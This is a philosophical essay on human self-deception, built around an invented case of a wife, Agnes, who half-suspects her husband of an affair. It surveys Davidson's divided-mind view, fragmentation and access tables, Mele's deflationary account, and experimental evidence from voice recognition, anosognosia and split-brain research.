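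If Figdor is right, no rule of language prevents a part of Agnes from having beliefs. But to show that a particular part has them, we would need a model of belief that fits both people and that part, and Pears offers none. Choosing between two smells is also far simpler than believing that Ralph is unfaithful.

### Who is irrational, and who is to blame?

Suppose that the subsystem can have beliefs and that it deceives Agnes's main system. It is then hard to find anyone who is irrational. The subsystem wants the main system to trust Ralph and takes sensible steps to bring this about. The main system reaches the wrong conclusion but, as Griffioen points out, thinks it has good reasons. Like a fraud victim, it is careless at worst. Bordes argues that this isn't really self-deception, because one part has deceived another and Agnes hasn't deceived herself.

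We could reply that Agnes as a whole is irrational, even though each part of her behaves reasonably. Similarly, a company can mislead its customers about a car if its engineers know that the brakes are faulty but never speak to customers, and its sales staff sincerely believe that the brakes are fine. But this reply works only if both beliefs are Agnes's. If the hidden belief belonged to the subsystem alone, its conflict with hers would no more make her irrational than a disagreement with her neighbour would.

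The same difficulty affects blame. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether someone who divides the self-deceiver should hold the deceiving part responsible and treat the other as its helpless victim. The philosopher W. K. Clifford imagined a shipowner who knows his ship is in poor condition, stifles his doubts and sends it to sea, where it sinks with everyone on board. Clifford held him responsible for the deaths, because he had no right to believe the ship was safe on the evidence he had. The owner could hardly defend himself by saying that a subsystem had stifled the doubts. The philosopher Raziel Abelson, whom Griffioen quotes, complained that such explanations turn a person into a battlefield for competing forces, so that the person no longer acts at all.

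Bordes finds another puzzle about blame in Elster's example of self-deceived Germans who noticed during the Second World War that their Jewish neighbours were disappearing. We might blame them for believing, against the evidence, that nothing was wrong, but she suggests that they would seem blameless if they also believed the truth. This seems backwards, because if the true belief was theirs, they already knew enough to act and so had less excuse for doing nothing. The true belief would help to excuse them only if it belonged to a part of them from which they could learn nothing.

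Self-deceivers may sometimes have an excuse that doesn't depend on dividing them into parts. Neil Levy argues that we should stop presuming that they are responsible for deceiving themselves. People can guard against a bias only if something warns them of it, and a strong enough wish can remove every trace of doubt. This excuse is weaker for Agnes than for someone who never worried, because she has flashes of doubt and could ask her friend what she saw. Suppose she instead persuades her sister to lend Ralph her savings, and he spends them on the other woman. Her sister would have good reason to blame Agnes, and would take little comfort in hearing that only a part of Agnes had known.

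## Can a mind be divided without adding a second believer?

Davidson also divided the self-deceiver's mind, but he attributed every belief to the person. He developed this view in the essays *Paradoxes of Irrationality* (1982), *Deception and Division* (1986) and *Who is Fooled?* (1997). On his account, a part of Agnes's mind is a group of her own beliefs and desires that has stopped interacting properly with the rest. If there is any scheming, Agnes herself does it.

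### Causes that are not reasons

We normally explain what people do and think by giving their reasons. If Agnes wants tea and thinks there is no milk in the fridge, these thoughts both cause her to go to the shop and make it sensible to go. Davidson held that when someone is irrational, one thought still causes another but doesn't make it sensible. He imagined a young man who wishes he had a well-turned calf and therefore comes to believe that he has one. The wish gives him a reason to want the belief, which is pleasant, but the wish is not evidence about his legs.

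This makes irrational beliefs hard to explain. If we treat the young man's wish as a blind force, like a blow to the head, the belief it causes can't be irrational, any more than a bruise can. We could instead treat the wish as a thought. But we usually explain one thought by another by showing that the second was a reason for the first, and if the wish were a reason for his belief, the belief would be rational.

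Davidson based his solution on how one person's mind can affect another's. Suppose I want you to come into my garden, so I grow a beautiful flower there, and you come in to look at it. My desire caused you to want to come in, but it wasn't your reason for coming, and you may not have known about it. This isn't puzzling, because the cause was in my mind and the effect was in yours. Davidson proposed that within one mind, too, a mental state can cause another without being a reason for it, if the two are separate enough.

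The boundary between two parts of a mind therefore lies where the relations between reasons break down. In *Deception and Division*, Davidson put a boundary between any two beliefs that obviously conflict. If Agnes believes both that Ralph is faithful and that he isn't, a boundary separates those beliefs. She couldn't find it by introspection, because Davidson regarded such boundaries as aids to describing irrationality coherently. Pears thought this functional criterion fitted the facts too easily, and Davidson seems to have accepted much of the complaint. He wrote in 1997 that he had only wanted to show how self-deception was conceivable, not to give a revealing psychological explanation of it.

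Sebastian Gardner's way of drawing the boundary is less open to Pears's complaint. Henden explains in *Weakness of Will and Divisions of the Mind* (2004) that Gardner's parts are lasting groups of attitudes that form around a person's goals, and that each group holds together because its members support one another. Agnes's suspicion fits with her memory of the friend's report and her dislike of the restaurant, and all three fit poorly with her trust in Ralph. They would tend to separate from that trust together. We could look for a group like this without first deciding that Agnes was irrational.

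The parts of a divided mind, as Davidson describes them, share most of their contents. In *Who is Fooled?* he supposed that Ronald Reagan knew he had approved a deal to trade arms for hostages, and had also persuaded himself that he hadn't. The two territories in Reagan's mind would share nearly all his beliefs and desires. One would also contain his memory of the deal and the other his denial of it, each with some supporting ideas. Agnes's two territories would share her background beliefs about Ralph and marriage. Her two beliefs about his fidelity couldn't contradict each other without that shared background. Davidson called the result "a single mind not wholly integrated", and said that the idea of a division didn't require a little agent inside it.

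### What the self-deceiver walls off

Davidson's main example of self-deception is Carlos, who is about to take his driving test. Carlos has failed it twice and his instructor is discouraging, but he knows the examiner and has faith in his own charm. He can see that his evidence as a whole points to failure. The thought is painful, so he tries to believe that he will pass, perhaps by dwelling on the examiner and pushing the instructor's remarks into the background. Davidson saw nothing irrational in acting to spare oneself pain. But if Carlos manages to form the belief, he will believe he will pass while still aware that he has better reasons to think he will fail.

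Carlos normally follows the requirement of total evidence, which would take him from "my evidence points to failure" to "I will probably fail". According to Davidson, he doesn't draw that conclusion because he has walled off the requirement itself. His desire to avoid the conclusion causes him to do this, but it doesn't justify ignoring the requirement, because there is no good reason to break one's own best standards of reasoning. So the irrational step is drawing the boundary. If an outright belief that he will fail drives him, that belief must go behind the boundary too, where it can still affect what he does, though not by giving him reasons.

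Suppose Agnes is like Carlos. She can list the Thursdays, the phone number and the friend's report, and even admit that together they look bad. The argument from missing evidence doesn't apply to her, because she isn't missing any. But she can't use the rule that would let her draw a conclusion about Ralph from her evidence. She can't have lost the rule altogether, though. Davidson thought that anyone with beliefs must accept it and mostly follow it, so Agnes must still weigh her evidence properly when she thinks about the weather or her sister's health.

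It is hard to say what the wall adds to this description. According to Davidson, accepting the requirement is mainly a matter of thinking in accordance with it. So walling it off from the subject of Ralph seems to mean only that Agnes doesn't follow it when she thinks about him, which we already knew.

Davidson described his differences from Pears as small, but they disagreed about what the self-deceiver must hide from herself. As Davidson understood him, Pears thought that she must hide how she came to her belief. Davidson replied that this would leave her in a pleasantly consistent frame of mind, and that it would be unclear whether she was ever irrational. He also thought that this frame of mind would be unlikely to last. Each late Thursday threatens Agnes's trust again, and her awareness of the evidence makes her keep defending it. Davidson saw no obvious reason why either territory should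 be closed to consciousness. Agnes could be conscious of her trust at breakfast and of her suspicion in the car, as long as she never considered them together.

But if Agnes herself is the deceiver, the dynamic paradox returns. Davidson denied that people can literally lie to themselves, because a liar intends to hide an intention from the person she is lying to, and Agnes can't hide an intention from herself while forming it. He thought self-deception required less. He could deceive himself about how bald he was by choosing flattering views and lighting, and sometimes it is enough to turn one's attention away on purpose. Agnes could decide not to think about the phone bill tonight without hiding that decision from herself. However, Davidson's definition also requires her to act with the intention of making herself believe that Ralph is faithful, which is a stronger intention than the intention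 to avoid thinking about the bill.

### Could we do without the boundary?

John Heil argued in *Minds Divided* (1989) that Davidson's theory was "gratuitously complex". His example of weakness of will, or acting against one's own better judgement, is a man who judges that he shouldn't insult Wayne but does so anyway. Heil's explanation is that a desire can be stronger than its place in our ranking of reasons suggests. The man ranked his desire to insult Wayne low, but it was strong enough to move him, and we can understand this without dividing his mind.

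Amen, in *Davidson on Irrationality and Division*, replies that Heil has described weakness of will without explaining what is puzzling about it. On Davidson's theory of practical reasoning, the man's intention to insult Wayne contradicts a general principle he also accepts, that one should do whatever one judges best all things considered. It doesn't contradict his judgement that, given certain reasons, it would be better not to insult Wayne. Amen argues that unless we put the principle and the intention in different parts of the mind, we have to interpret the man as believing an outright contradiction.

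This reply works only if breaking a principle amounts to contradicting it. People who accept that they should floss every night often go to bed without flossing, and we don't usually credit them with contradictory beliefs. Heil's explanation therefore seems good enough for many cases of weak will. It is less useful for Agnes if she really believes both that Ralph is faithful and that he isn't. The strength of her wish could explain why she trusts him, but we would still need to explain why she doesn't put the two beliefs together.

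Henden draws a simpler lesson from Davidson's garden example. My desire brings you into the garden only indirectly, by getting you to notice a flower, so it isn't your reason for coming in. A desire can work just as indirectly within one mind, for example by causing a man to ignore his principles, so that he acts against them. This takes several steps between the cause and the effect, but not two parts of a mind. Henden also mentions Davidson's example of someone who hums a tune to remember a name. The humming is a mental cause of the memory but not a reason for it, and nobody would divide a mind to explain this. Agnes's wish might likewise lead her to dwell on Ralph's assurances and so to trust him. Like Heil's proposal, this explains how she comes to trust him but not how an opposite belief survives alongside her trust.

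Even if no part of Agnes is scheming, Davidson can distinguish her self-deception from wishful thinking, in which a wish causes a belief and nobody deceives anybody. He held that a wishful thinker need not do anything, whereas a self-deceiver does something in order to change her own view, and does it because she recognises where the evidence points. The philosopher Dion Scott-Kakures, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, drew a similar contrast in 2002, saying that self-deceivers willingly take part in directing their own thinking, while wishful thinkers have no active, conscious role. But if this is the difference, Agnes is a self-deceiver because of how she directs her attention, not because of the boundary in her mind, and we could describe how she directs it without mentioning a boundary.

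### One believer with several maps

David Lewis's mistake about the railway and Nassau Street in Princeton suggests that a mind can be divided without irrational causes. In 1982 he explained that his beliefs were fragmented, so that they appeared as different consistent bodies of belief at different times. A fragment is a body of a person's information that guides some of their tasks but not others.

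Egan describes Lewis as having two maps. The map he used by the railway showed both the railway and the street running north–south, and the map he used in the street showed both running east–west. His belief that they were parallel was on both maps, so it was always available. Many philosophers follow Frank Ramsey in thinking of belief as a map by which we steer. Egan borrows Seth Yalcin's revision of this idea, in which belief is an atlas and we turn to different pages for different purposes.

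Egan argues that a single map containing contradictions would not explain how Lewis behaved. Lewis acted sensibly on one picture of Princeton in some places and on another picture elsewhere. He didn't act like someone who thought the town had an impossible layout, and it is hard to say what such a person would do. Similarly, when Agnes drives, she behaves like a wife who suspects her husband, Ralph, and when she talks, she behaves like one who trusts him, but she never behaves like someone who thinks he is both faithful and unfaithful.

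Different fragments can also guide a person at the same time. Egan adapts the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's example of a shrewd but inarticulate chess player. In Egan's version, Ron plays expert chess in a common room while sincerely giving terrible advice to the people at the other boards. We need one set of beliefs to explain his moves and another to explain his advice. Similarly, Agnes could tell a passenger how devoted Ralph is while she takes the long way round.

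New information needn't reach every fragment. Egan points out that if all of a person's fragments absorbed all new evidence, they would gradually become alike, and it would be a mystery how anyone became fragmented. So a complete model should also specify which evidence each fragment responds to. If the news about Ralph's cousin changed how Agnes talked about the restaurant but not how she drove, we would conclude that it had reached only some of her fragments.

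Egan argues that fragmentation can be useful when people are stuck with an unreliable way of forming beliefs, because it keeps the resulting beliefs away from the others. If Agnes tends to believe whatever gossip she has just heard, it may be better for the gossip to affect which route she takes than to affect her marriage. But Rayo and Elga say in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* that rationality requires ordinary people to often follow trains of thought that make their minds more unified. Agnes seems to avoid those trains of thought when they concern Ralph, whereas Lewis had merely not got round to his.

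### An access table for Agnes

In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) give a simple method for describing a fragmented mind. They start with Jack, who rarely sees Beatrice Ogden, his neighbour in apartment 23-H. When asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, Jack replies at once that she is the person in 23-H, but when asked for the name of the person in 23-H, he struggles and can't answer. If we say that Jack believes Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, we should expect him to answer both questions, and if we say that he doesn't, we should expect him to answer neither.

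Elga and Rayo therefore replace the single statement about what Jack believes with an access table. Each row lists a situation in which he has to act and the information he can immediately use there, which may be false. To predict what Jack will do, we find the row for his situation and ask which action would best satisfy his desires if the information in that row were true.

If Agnes does use the information that Ralph is having an affair when she drives, part of her access table might look like this.

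| Task | What Agnes can use |
|---|---|
| Choosing a route home on a Thursday | Ralph is probably at the restaurant with another woman. He comes home late on Thursdays. |
| Deciding where to shop | Ralph and the woman go to that part of town. He comes home late on Thursdays. |
| Saying whether Ralph is faithful | Ralph is faithful. He comes home late on Thursdays. |
| Planning their anniversary | Ralph is faithful. He comes home late on Thursdays. |

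On a Thursday, Agnes wants to get home without a painful scene so, given the information in the first row, it makes sense for her to take the long way. When a neighbour asks after Ralph, she wants to give an honest answer, so she says he is faithful.

Pears's theory needed a table with a column for each part of Agnes, and each part had its own beliefs, wants and blind spots. The access table has no such columns, because it ascribes beliefs only to Agnes as a whole and not to any part of her. For the purpose of choosing a route, she believes that Ralph is having an affair, and for the purpose of talking about him, she believes that he is faithful.

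This also changes what it means to lack access to the total evidence. Elga and Rayo prefer to fill the rows with degrees of confidence, so we can reuse the earlier invented figures. Agnes would be 94% confident of an affair when driving and 8% confident when talking, while her total evidence supports 83%. Earlier, it seemed that each part could be perfectly rational given its own evidence. But if Agnes is the only believer, all the evidence is hers, and her confidence is wrong in both rows because she fails to use some of it. The argument from missing evidence was meant to show that a part has no beliefs, so it doesn't count against a view that ascribes beliefs only to Agnes.

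But a table like this doesn't explain why Agnes can't use the information about the affair when she talks. Jack's table has the same form as hers, yet he has an ordinary bad memory and isn't deceiving himself. To capture the difference, we would have to add that Agnes's wish restricts what she can use, and explain how. Fragmentation shows how one person can have both beliefs, which resolves the static paradox but not the dynamic one.

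It also doesn't guarantee that every case has only one believer. Egan asks how fragmented a mind could become before we stopped treating it as one person's. We can imagine a body that one agent seems to control by day and another by night, but he doesn't think it is easy to say where the cutoff is. Agnes is far from it, since her fragments differ over little except Ralph.

### Does the question of location go away?

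If no part of Agnes has the belief, we might stop asking which part it is in. Elga and Rayo encourage this by saying nothing about how the mind works inside. The rows of an access table needn't correspond to separate mechanisms, and two aliens with completely different brains could have the same table. The information also needn't be stored in advance. Elga and Rayo borrow a comparison with book buyers, who care only that their books arrive quickly, not whether the seller took them from a warehouse or printed them to order.

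However, something in Agnes must make the information about the affair available when she drives and unavailable when she talks. Perhaps her brain stores it twice, or stores it once and retrieves it only in response to certain cues. We can still ask where the information is and what blocks it, but these are now questions about how her brain works. Egan notes that some defenders of fragmentation want fragments to match the way people's minds store information. On their version, we could still ask where a fragment is, but locating it wouldn't show that it was a believer.

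Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, thinks that fragments, as philosophers usually invoke them, don't correspond to anything psychological. The danger is that we can always draw the boundaries between fragments to fit what someone has done. Suppose Agnes takes the short way home one rainy Thursday. We could add a row to the table for wet Thursdays, and another if she did something different on the next wet Thursday. A table like this could fit any behaviour, but it would only list what she did. Egan agrees that some pattern of behaviour should make it wrong to explain a person's actions by their beliefs.

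Elga and Rayo, who cite Norby on this point, reply that the rows should be narrow enough to capture as many of the person's rational dispositions as possible, but broad enough to describe them systematically. This is sensible, and we can test a table by trying it on new cases. The table is useless if nearly every new case requires a new row. But if Agnes's sister suggests dinner near the restaurant on a Thursday, a row about going to that part of town already predicts that Agnes will find an excuse.

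This doesn't fully answer Norby, because a table could yield good predictions without describing anything in Agnes's head. Elga and Rayo leave open whether there is a fact about which table is really Agnes's, or whether a table is a model that we judge by its usefulness, without claiming that she really has it. Someone who takes the second view could agree with Norby that fragments aren't psychological things and still use them. Wolfgang Schwarz thinks fragmentation looks promising as an explanation of why people fail to put together what they know, but he too calls it a crude simplification.

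### Two accounts without a division

Mele needs neither parts nor fragments. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists six conditions that he thinks are together enough for a person to enter self-deception. Agnes would meet them if:

1. Her belief that Ralph is faithful is false.
2. Her motives bias the way she treats the evidence.
3. This bias causes her belief in a normal way.
4. The evidence she has supports an affair better than it supports his faithfulness.
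5. She consciously believes that there is a significant chance of an affair.
6. She reaches her belief by reflecting critically, and wrongly thinks that her reasoning is on the right track.

Mele added the last two conditions in 2012 in response to critics. The fifth is important for Agnes's detours. If she thinks there is a significant chance that Ralph is at the restaurant, she has enough reason to avoid it, even if she believes on balance that he is at work. She can also sincerely say that he is faithful, just as people sincerely say that a flight will be on time and still take a book in case it is delayed. A single, moderate level of suspicion would explain both what she says and why she takes the detours.

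Mele also replies to Bermúdez's objection that people don't deceive themselves about everything they wish were true. He draws on psychological theories in which people test their beliefs in ways that help them avoid the mistakes that would harm them most. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Josh loves a certain gourmet chocolate. He would be happier wrongly believing that its makers don't exploit farmers than wrongly believing that they do, so he is biased towards believing that they don't. Agnes demands a lot of evidence before believing that Ralph is cheating, because she might wreck a good marriage if she were wrong. She also doesn't give herself the benefit of the doubt about whether she can sing, since a mistake might lead her to embarrass herself at her sister's wedding. This could also explain why the jealous husband believes what he least wants to be true, if he dreads being made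 a fool of most.

But a moderate suspicion can't explain everything Agnes might do. Suppose she quietly moved her savings to an account Ralph couldn't reach, and in the same week sincerely assured her sister that it was safe to lend him money. Moving the savings would suggest she thought an affair was quite likely, and encouraging the loan that she thought it very unlikely. No single level of confidence fits both actions well, so we would have more reason to say she was using different information for different tasks.

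Schwitzgebel would question the assumption that Agnes must have a definite belief about Ralph. In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, he considers people who sincerely endorse egalitarian views but are less ready to see academic brilliance in a woman than in a man. He thinks it isn't quite right to say that they really or fully have the beliefs they endorse. Some may lack those beliefs, and others may be in a muddled state in between. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he and Eric Funkhouser have applied the idea of in-between believing to self-deception.

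On this view, once we have described what Agnes says, how she drives, what would surprise her and what would hurt her, there may be no further fact about whether she believes there is an affair, just as there may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald. The static paradox would then disappear, since Agnes would not fully have either of the contradictory beliefs. We also couldn't settle the question by finding a hidden part of her that plainly believes the truth.

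Egan finds it an interesting question how far this differs from fragmentation. Schwitzgebel would have to describe which dispositions Agnes shows in which circumstances to predict anything about her, and that description might look a lot like her access table. They would still disagree about how to sum it up. With the table, we can say that Agnes believes in the affair when she is driving. Schwitzgebel could accept every row and still deny that she plainly believes it, because he thinks a full belief shows itself across her life, not only in the car.

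## What do experiments on people show about separately held beliefs?

Agnes is invented, so we can give her whatever detours a theory needs. With real people, psychologists have to compare what a person says with some other response, such as how much her palms sweat, how long she takes to answer or which hand she answers with. If that response depends on information that she denies, part of her may hold a belief that the rest of her lacks.

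### Disowned voices

Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim (1979), in *Self-deception: A concept in search of a phenomenon*, set four conditions for self-deception. A self-deceiver holds two contradictory beliefs, holds them at the same time, is unaware of one of them, and has a motive for being unaware of it. To find people who met all four, they asked 60 undergraduates to identify recorded voices, including their own. People tend to dislike recordings of themselves, which gives them a motive for not recognising one. Some students said that their own voice was someone else's, but they sweated slightly, as people usually do when they recognise a voice. Gur and Sackeim took the spoken answer as evidence of one belief and the sweating as evidence of its opposite. Other measures suggested that the students didn't know they had made a mistake.

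In a second experiment, the researchers first gave each of another 60 undergraduates an experience of success or failure. Those who had failed misidentified their own voices more often, and those who had succeeded made more mistakes about other people's. This is roughly what we would expect if people who have just failed prefer not to be confronted with themselves.

Mele doubted that the skin response expressed a belief, because the body might react to one's own voice at a lower threshold than even an unconscious belief requires. By Stich's standard, a state whose only effect is sweaty palms is also a poor candidate for a belief. The second experiment doesn't remove this doubt, because failure could make students slower to accept that a voice was theirs whether or not any part of them had recognised it.

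*Voice recognition and self-deception* (Gibbins and Douglas, 1985) reported almost the same results with the voices of acquaintances as with the listener's own. Self-deception is an implausible explanation when your skin responds to a colleague's voice that you fail to place. Mele added that even if the response did show a belief, it might only be the belief that the voice was familiar, which is compatible with thinking that it belongs to someone else.

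PsyPost's *Your body exhibits subtle physiological changes when you engage in self-deception* describes a later experiment with a similar weakness. Participants sweated most when deliberately deceiving someone, least when telling the truth, and a middling amount when unsure how well they had performed. Being unsure is mildly stressful, so the middling response need not be a trace of unconscious deception.

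### Cheating on a heart test

In 1984 George Quattrone and Amos Tversky measured something people do on purpose instead of a bodily reaction. People at a medical facility kept an arm in cold water until they could no longer stand it. The researchers then told them, falsely, that the effect of exercise on their tolerance for cold would reveal whether they had an inborn heart condition that shortens life. Some heard that exercise raises tolerance in people with the condition, and others heard that it lowers it. After a minute on an exercise bike, they put the arm back in the water. Most now lasted longer or gave up sooner, whichever meant a healthy heart, and most denied having tried to. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, think this experiment is perhaps the cleanest challenge to views like Mele's.

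Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many of the subjects who denied trying to influence their results also believed, without being aware of it, that they had tried. Mele replied that the results can be explained without this second belief, because the subjects wanted good news and knew which result would be good news. People often act on a motive without believing at any level that they are acting on it. For example, a woman may enrol in law school to win her parents' love while thinking that she simply wants to be a lawyer.

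Mijović-Prelec and Prelec object that these people were manufacturing evidence, not just misreading it. They argue that to do this, something in them had to register both how long they would naturally have lasted and how long they lasted by trying. But an urge to hold on a bit longer would have produced the same results without registering either, just as a runner can speed up when a friend is watching without having a view about how fast she would otherwise have run.

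A sizeable minority did admit to trying, and they were pessimistic about their hearts. So the self-deception seems to have worked only on people who didn't notice it. Not noticing is easier when the evidence is vague. *Self-deception requires vagueness* (Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer, 2010) reports four experiments in which people tracked a dot as fast as they could after being told that speed was a sign of above-average or below-average intelligence. They cheated in the flattering direction when the feedback on their speed was vague, but not when it gave precise values. Agnes might likewise find it harder to keep trusting Ralph if her friend had taken a photograph.

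### An actor and an interpreter

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec built a mathematical model in which this kind of cheating makes sense. They divide a person into an actor, which chooses what she does and says, and an interpreter, which can't inspect the actor's beliefs. The interpreter treats the actor's choices as signals, infers from them alone what she must believe, and produces the feelings to match.

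Let θ be some hidden fact about the person, such as how sensitive she is to cold, and let θ° be its true value. The actor chooses the action x that makes this total as large as possible:

V(x, θ°) = u(x, θ°) + λ Σ v(θ) p(θ | x)

The first term, u, is the ordinary value of the action, which for keeping an arm in icy water is mostly the pain. In the second term, v(θ) is how pleasant or unpleasant it would be to learn that the hidden fact was θ, and p(θ | x) is the probability the interpreter gives θ after observing x. The sum is over all possible values of θ, and λ is the weight the person gives to good news about herself. If λ is large enough, she will put up with extra pain to produce a reassuring result.

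In a case like Agnes's, the hidden fact is how she herself reads the evidence about Ralph. Her deep belief guides what she does and says, her stated belief is what she says, and her experienced belief is what the interpreter concludes from her words. Saying that Ralph is faithful will make her feel that he is if the interpreter takes her words at face value, but it will comfort her very little if the interpreter allows for her wish to hear good news. She still has a reason to say it, because the interpreter would believe "I'm not sure about Ralph" at once. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec think this could explain why self-deceivers are so touchy. They describe a doctoral student with almost nothing to show for six years' work, who announced that she would finish her dissertation within the year. When a friend laughed at the idea, she threw a glass of sherry over him.

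They tested the model on 85 Princeton students who were unfamiliar with Korean writing. The students first classified 100 Korean characters as more male-like or more female-like, and earned two cents whenever they agreed with the majority of an earlier group. They then saw the same characters in a random order. Before each one appeared, they guessed whether it would look male or female, and once it appeared, they classified it again. They earned two cents for each correct guess and each correct classification, but got no feedback until the end. The three best performers also got a $40 bonus, which depended on the guesses for some students and on the second classifications for others.

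Suppose a student guesses "male" and then sees a character that she first classified as female. She can admit that she guessed wrong, or decide that the character looks male after all. Changing her classification can't make the guess correct, and it will probably lose her money on the classification. Yet when the bonus depended on guesses, students switched a classification to match their guess on 23.4% of trials, and switched a matching classification to the opposite one on only 8.6%. The second figure measures how often they changed their minds for reasons other than matching their guess. When the bonus depended on classifications, the figures were 18.3% and 11.7%.

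The 30 most biased students confirmed their own guesses 76% of the time, although the guesses were blind. They were the most accurate group at first, agreeing with the majority on 66.2% of characters, but their agreement fell to 62.8% the second time. Confirming a guess did not make them more confident. It raised confidence most among students who confirmed about 65% of their guesses, a rate that is perhaps low enough not to seem suspicious. The most biased students also confirmed their guesses quickly, which Mijović-Prelec and Prelec take as a sign that they were suppressing the evidence rather than searching it for excuses.

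On one reading, a part of the person, the actor, believes that a character looks female but calls it male for the benefit of another part, the interpreter. But someone who always meant to confirm her guess could press the same key again after barely glancing at the character. She would answer quickly, often be wrong and be no more confident than before, without any part of her believing that the character looked female. For the moderately biased students, Mele could say that wanting to have guessed right skewed how the characters looked to them. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec accept that the inner "selves" are speculative. Their equations would fit two people just as well as two parts of one person, so a good fit can't show that the parts are believers.

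### Denying paralysis

After a stroke in the right half of the brain, some patients whose left arm is paralysed insist that nothing is wrong with it. Doctors call this anosognosia. One patient of the neurologist V. S. Ramachandran was asked to point at him with her left hand, and she blamed her arthritis when the hand didn't move. Another said she could see her finger an inch from his nose.

Ramachandran tested whether patients who deny that an arm is paralysed know at some level that it is. Porcher reports that Ramachandran gave three of them, over 19 trials in all, a choice between a task that needed one hand and a task that needed two, with a larger prize for the second. A patient who knew about her paralysis should have chosen the smaller prize, which she could win. The patients almost always chose the two-handed task. Ramachandran concluded that they either had no hidden knowledge of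 the paralysis or couldn't use it in choosing. So the denial guides what they do when there is something to gain, as well as what they say.

Neil Levy nevertheless argues that some of these patients believe that the arm is healthy and also believe, or strongly suspect, that it isn't. His most striking evidence comes from running cold or warm water into the ear, which makes the denial go away for a time. The water stimulates the organs of balance, and may activate the parts of the right hemisphere that detect when something is wrong. Levy cites a 1987 study as showing that patients then recognised that they had known about the paralysis all along. Van Fraassen thought we must be able to tell a self-deceiver almost exactly this.

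Porcher answers that it could be hindsight. Someone who has just realised that her arm doesn't work may find it hard to imagine that she ever thought otherwise. He adds that the brain might represent the paralysis without the patient believing that she is paralysed. Levy mentions patients who admit to a weak or paralysed arm after gentle prodding, but Porcher thinks they may have discovered the problem only at that point. Other patients boast, like the man who said that his paralysed arm was stronger than his good one. Ramachandran and Levy take the boast as a sign that he knew, at some level, that the arm was paralysed, but Porcher thinks he may have been making things up.

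Levy also relies on patients with neglect, who fail to notice things on their left. One of them saw two drawings of a house, identical except that the left side of one was on fire. She said the houses looked the same, but when asked which she would rather live in, she reliably picked the one that wasn't burning. Mijović-Prelec and colleagues had earlier described a patient who denied seeing targets on his left. He was slow to say "no" when there was no target anywhere, but when there was one on his left, he said "no" about as fast as he detected targets on his right, as if he had found it and stopped looking. The timing of his answers is better evidence than damp palms, because he controlled when he answered as well as what he said. But the information that there was a target may have cut his search short without being available for anything else. Porcher also notes that Levy gives no reason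 to think that what holds for neglect holds for denial of paralysis.

Porcher objects more generally that we ascribe beliefs to explain and predict behaviour, and that a pair of contradictory beliefs explains nothing. He thinks that when the evidence conflicts, we should describe the patient's condition in detail and stop asking what she believes. He is right if all we can say is that she believes her arm works and also believes that it doesn't. But contradictory beliefs could predict a good deal if we knew which tasks each one guided, as in Agnes's access table. Ramachandran's test is a problem for Levy because the hidden belief had a good opportunity to guide behaviour and didn't.

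### Cutting the connection

In split-brain patients, unlike people who deny their paralysis, we know what keeps the information apart. A surgeon has cut the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres connecting the two halves of the brain, to control epilepsy. The left hemisphere usually controls speech and the right hand, and receives what the eyes see to the right of centre. The right hemisphere controls the left hand and receives what the eyes see to the left.

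In the 1960s Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga began presenting things to one hemisphere at a time, by sight or touch. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf et al., 2025) describes a classic result. A patient sees "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right. He says that he saw only "dog", but when asked to draw with his left hand what he saw, he draws a fire. He never reports a hot dog. Touch gives similar results. Michael Miller, a researcher on that study, told UC Santa Barbara that patients with a comb in the left hand typically can't name it, but will run it through their hair if asked to use what they are holding.

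The two sides can also interfere with each other. The MIT Press Reader's *What Split-Brain Patients Reveal About Consciousness* describes a patient who said her left hand often did things on its own, and whose hands then fought until she burst into tears. It concludes that there are two conscious minds in one skull.

In *Split brain*, Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) challenged that conclusion. They tested two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut in surgery. As expected, neither could compare something on the left with something on the right. But both could report an object wherever it appeared in view, and often where and what it was, whether they answered in words, with the left hand or with the right. Pinto and colleagues concluded that each patient had divided perception but a single consciousness.

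Critics suspect cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere picks up clues from what the other makes the body do. For example, a slight turn of the eyes towards an object could reveal which side it was on. The patients' operations had also taken place decades earlier, and Discover reports that Pinto's team accepted that the patients' brains might have developed new ways to connect the two sides.

Bekir and colleagues replicated the classic result in more recent patients. When they touched a finger of one patient, TJ, she could point to the spot with the same hand on all 26 trials, but could show the matching spot on the other hand on only 4 of 30. She said she felt nothing when they put an object in her left hand, although that hand had located every touch. She copied most of a set of block patterns with her left hand, but with her right she couldn't even arrange four blocks in a square, and she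 said something was wrong with her vision.

Other results rest on very few trials. One patient, NR, named three of five objects placed in his left hand. The study counts this as failure because he might have got three right by luck. He also copied the block patterns perfectly with either hand, perhaps because he had practised similar tasks in rehabilitation.

A fourth patient, BT, still had about a centimetre of his corpus callosum, at the back. The researchers expected his hemispheres to share only visual information, but he passed every test, including all ten trials of matching touches across hands. They think his brain reorganised itself around the remaining fibres. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they first tested BT nearly six years after his operation, and the others between six months and three years after theirs. Still, BT's results suggest that even a very narrow connection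 between the hemispheres can be enough for a patient to behave as if his mind were undivided.

The dispute continued at a symposium in March 2026, whose abstracts appear in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026). Edward de Haan, who had worked with Pinto, argued that his patients' answers didn't depend on how they responded even when they were confident of having seen something, which he took as a sign of conscious awareness. Miller reported that some of the new patients showed no sign of unified control when they did a version of Pinto's task while a camera tracked their eyes, though his abstract gives no figures.

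### Counting the thinkers

The philosopher Elizabeth Schechter co-wrote the review *Split-Brain* with researchers from both camps (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020). She has argued that a split-brain patient contains two thinkers, one for each hemisphere. Thoughts can combine directly within a hemisphere, but between hemispheres they mostly affect each other as one person's thoughts affect another's, through something one side does and the other perceives. Cross-cueing therefore fits her view well. But she also thinks that the patient is one person, partly because neither thinker regards itself as anyone other than the whole patient.

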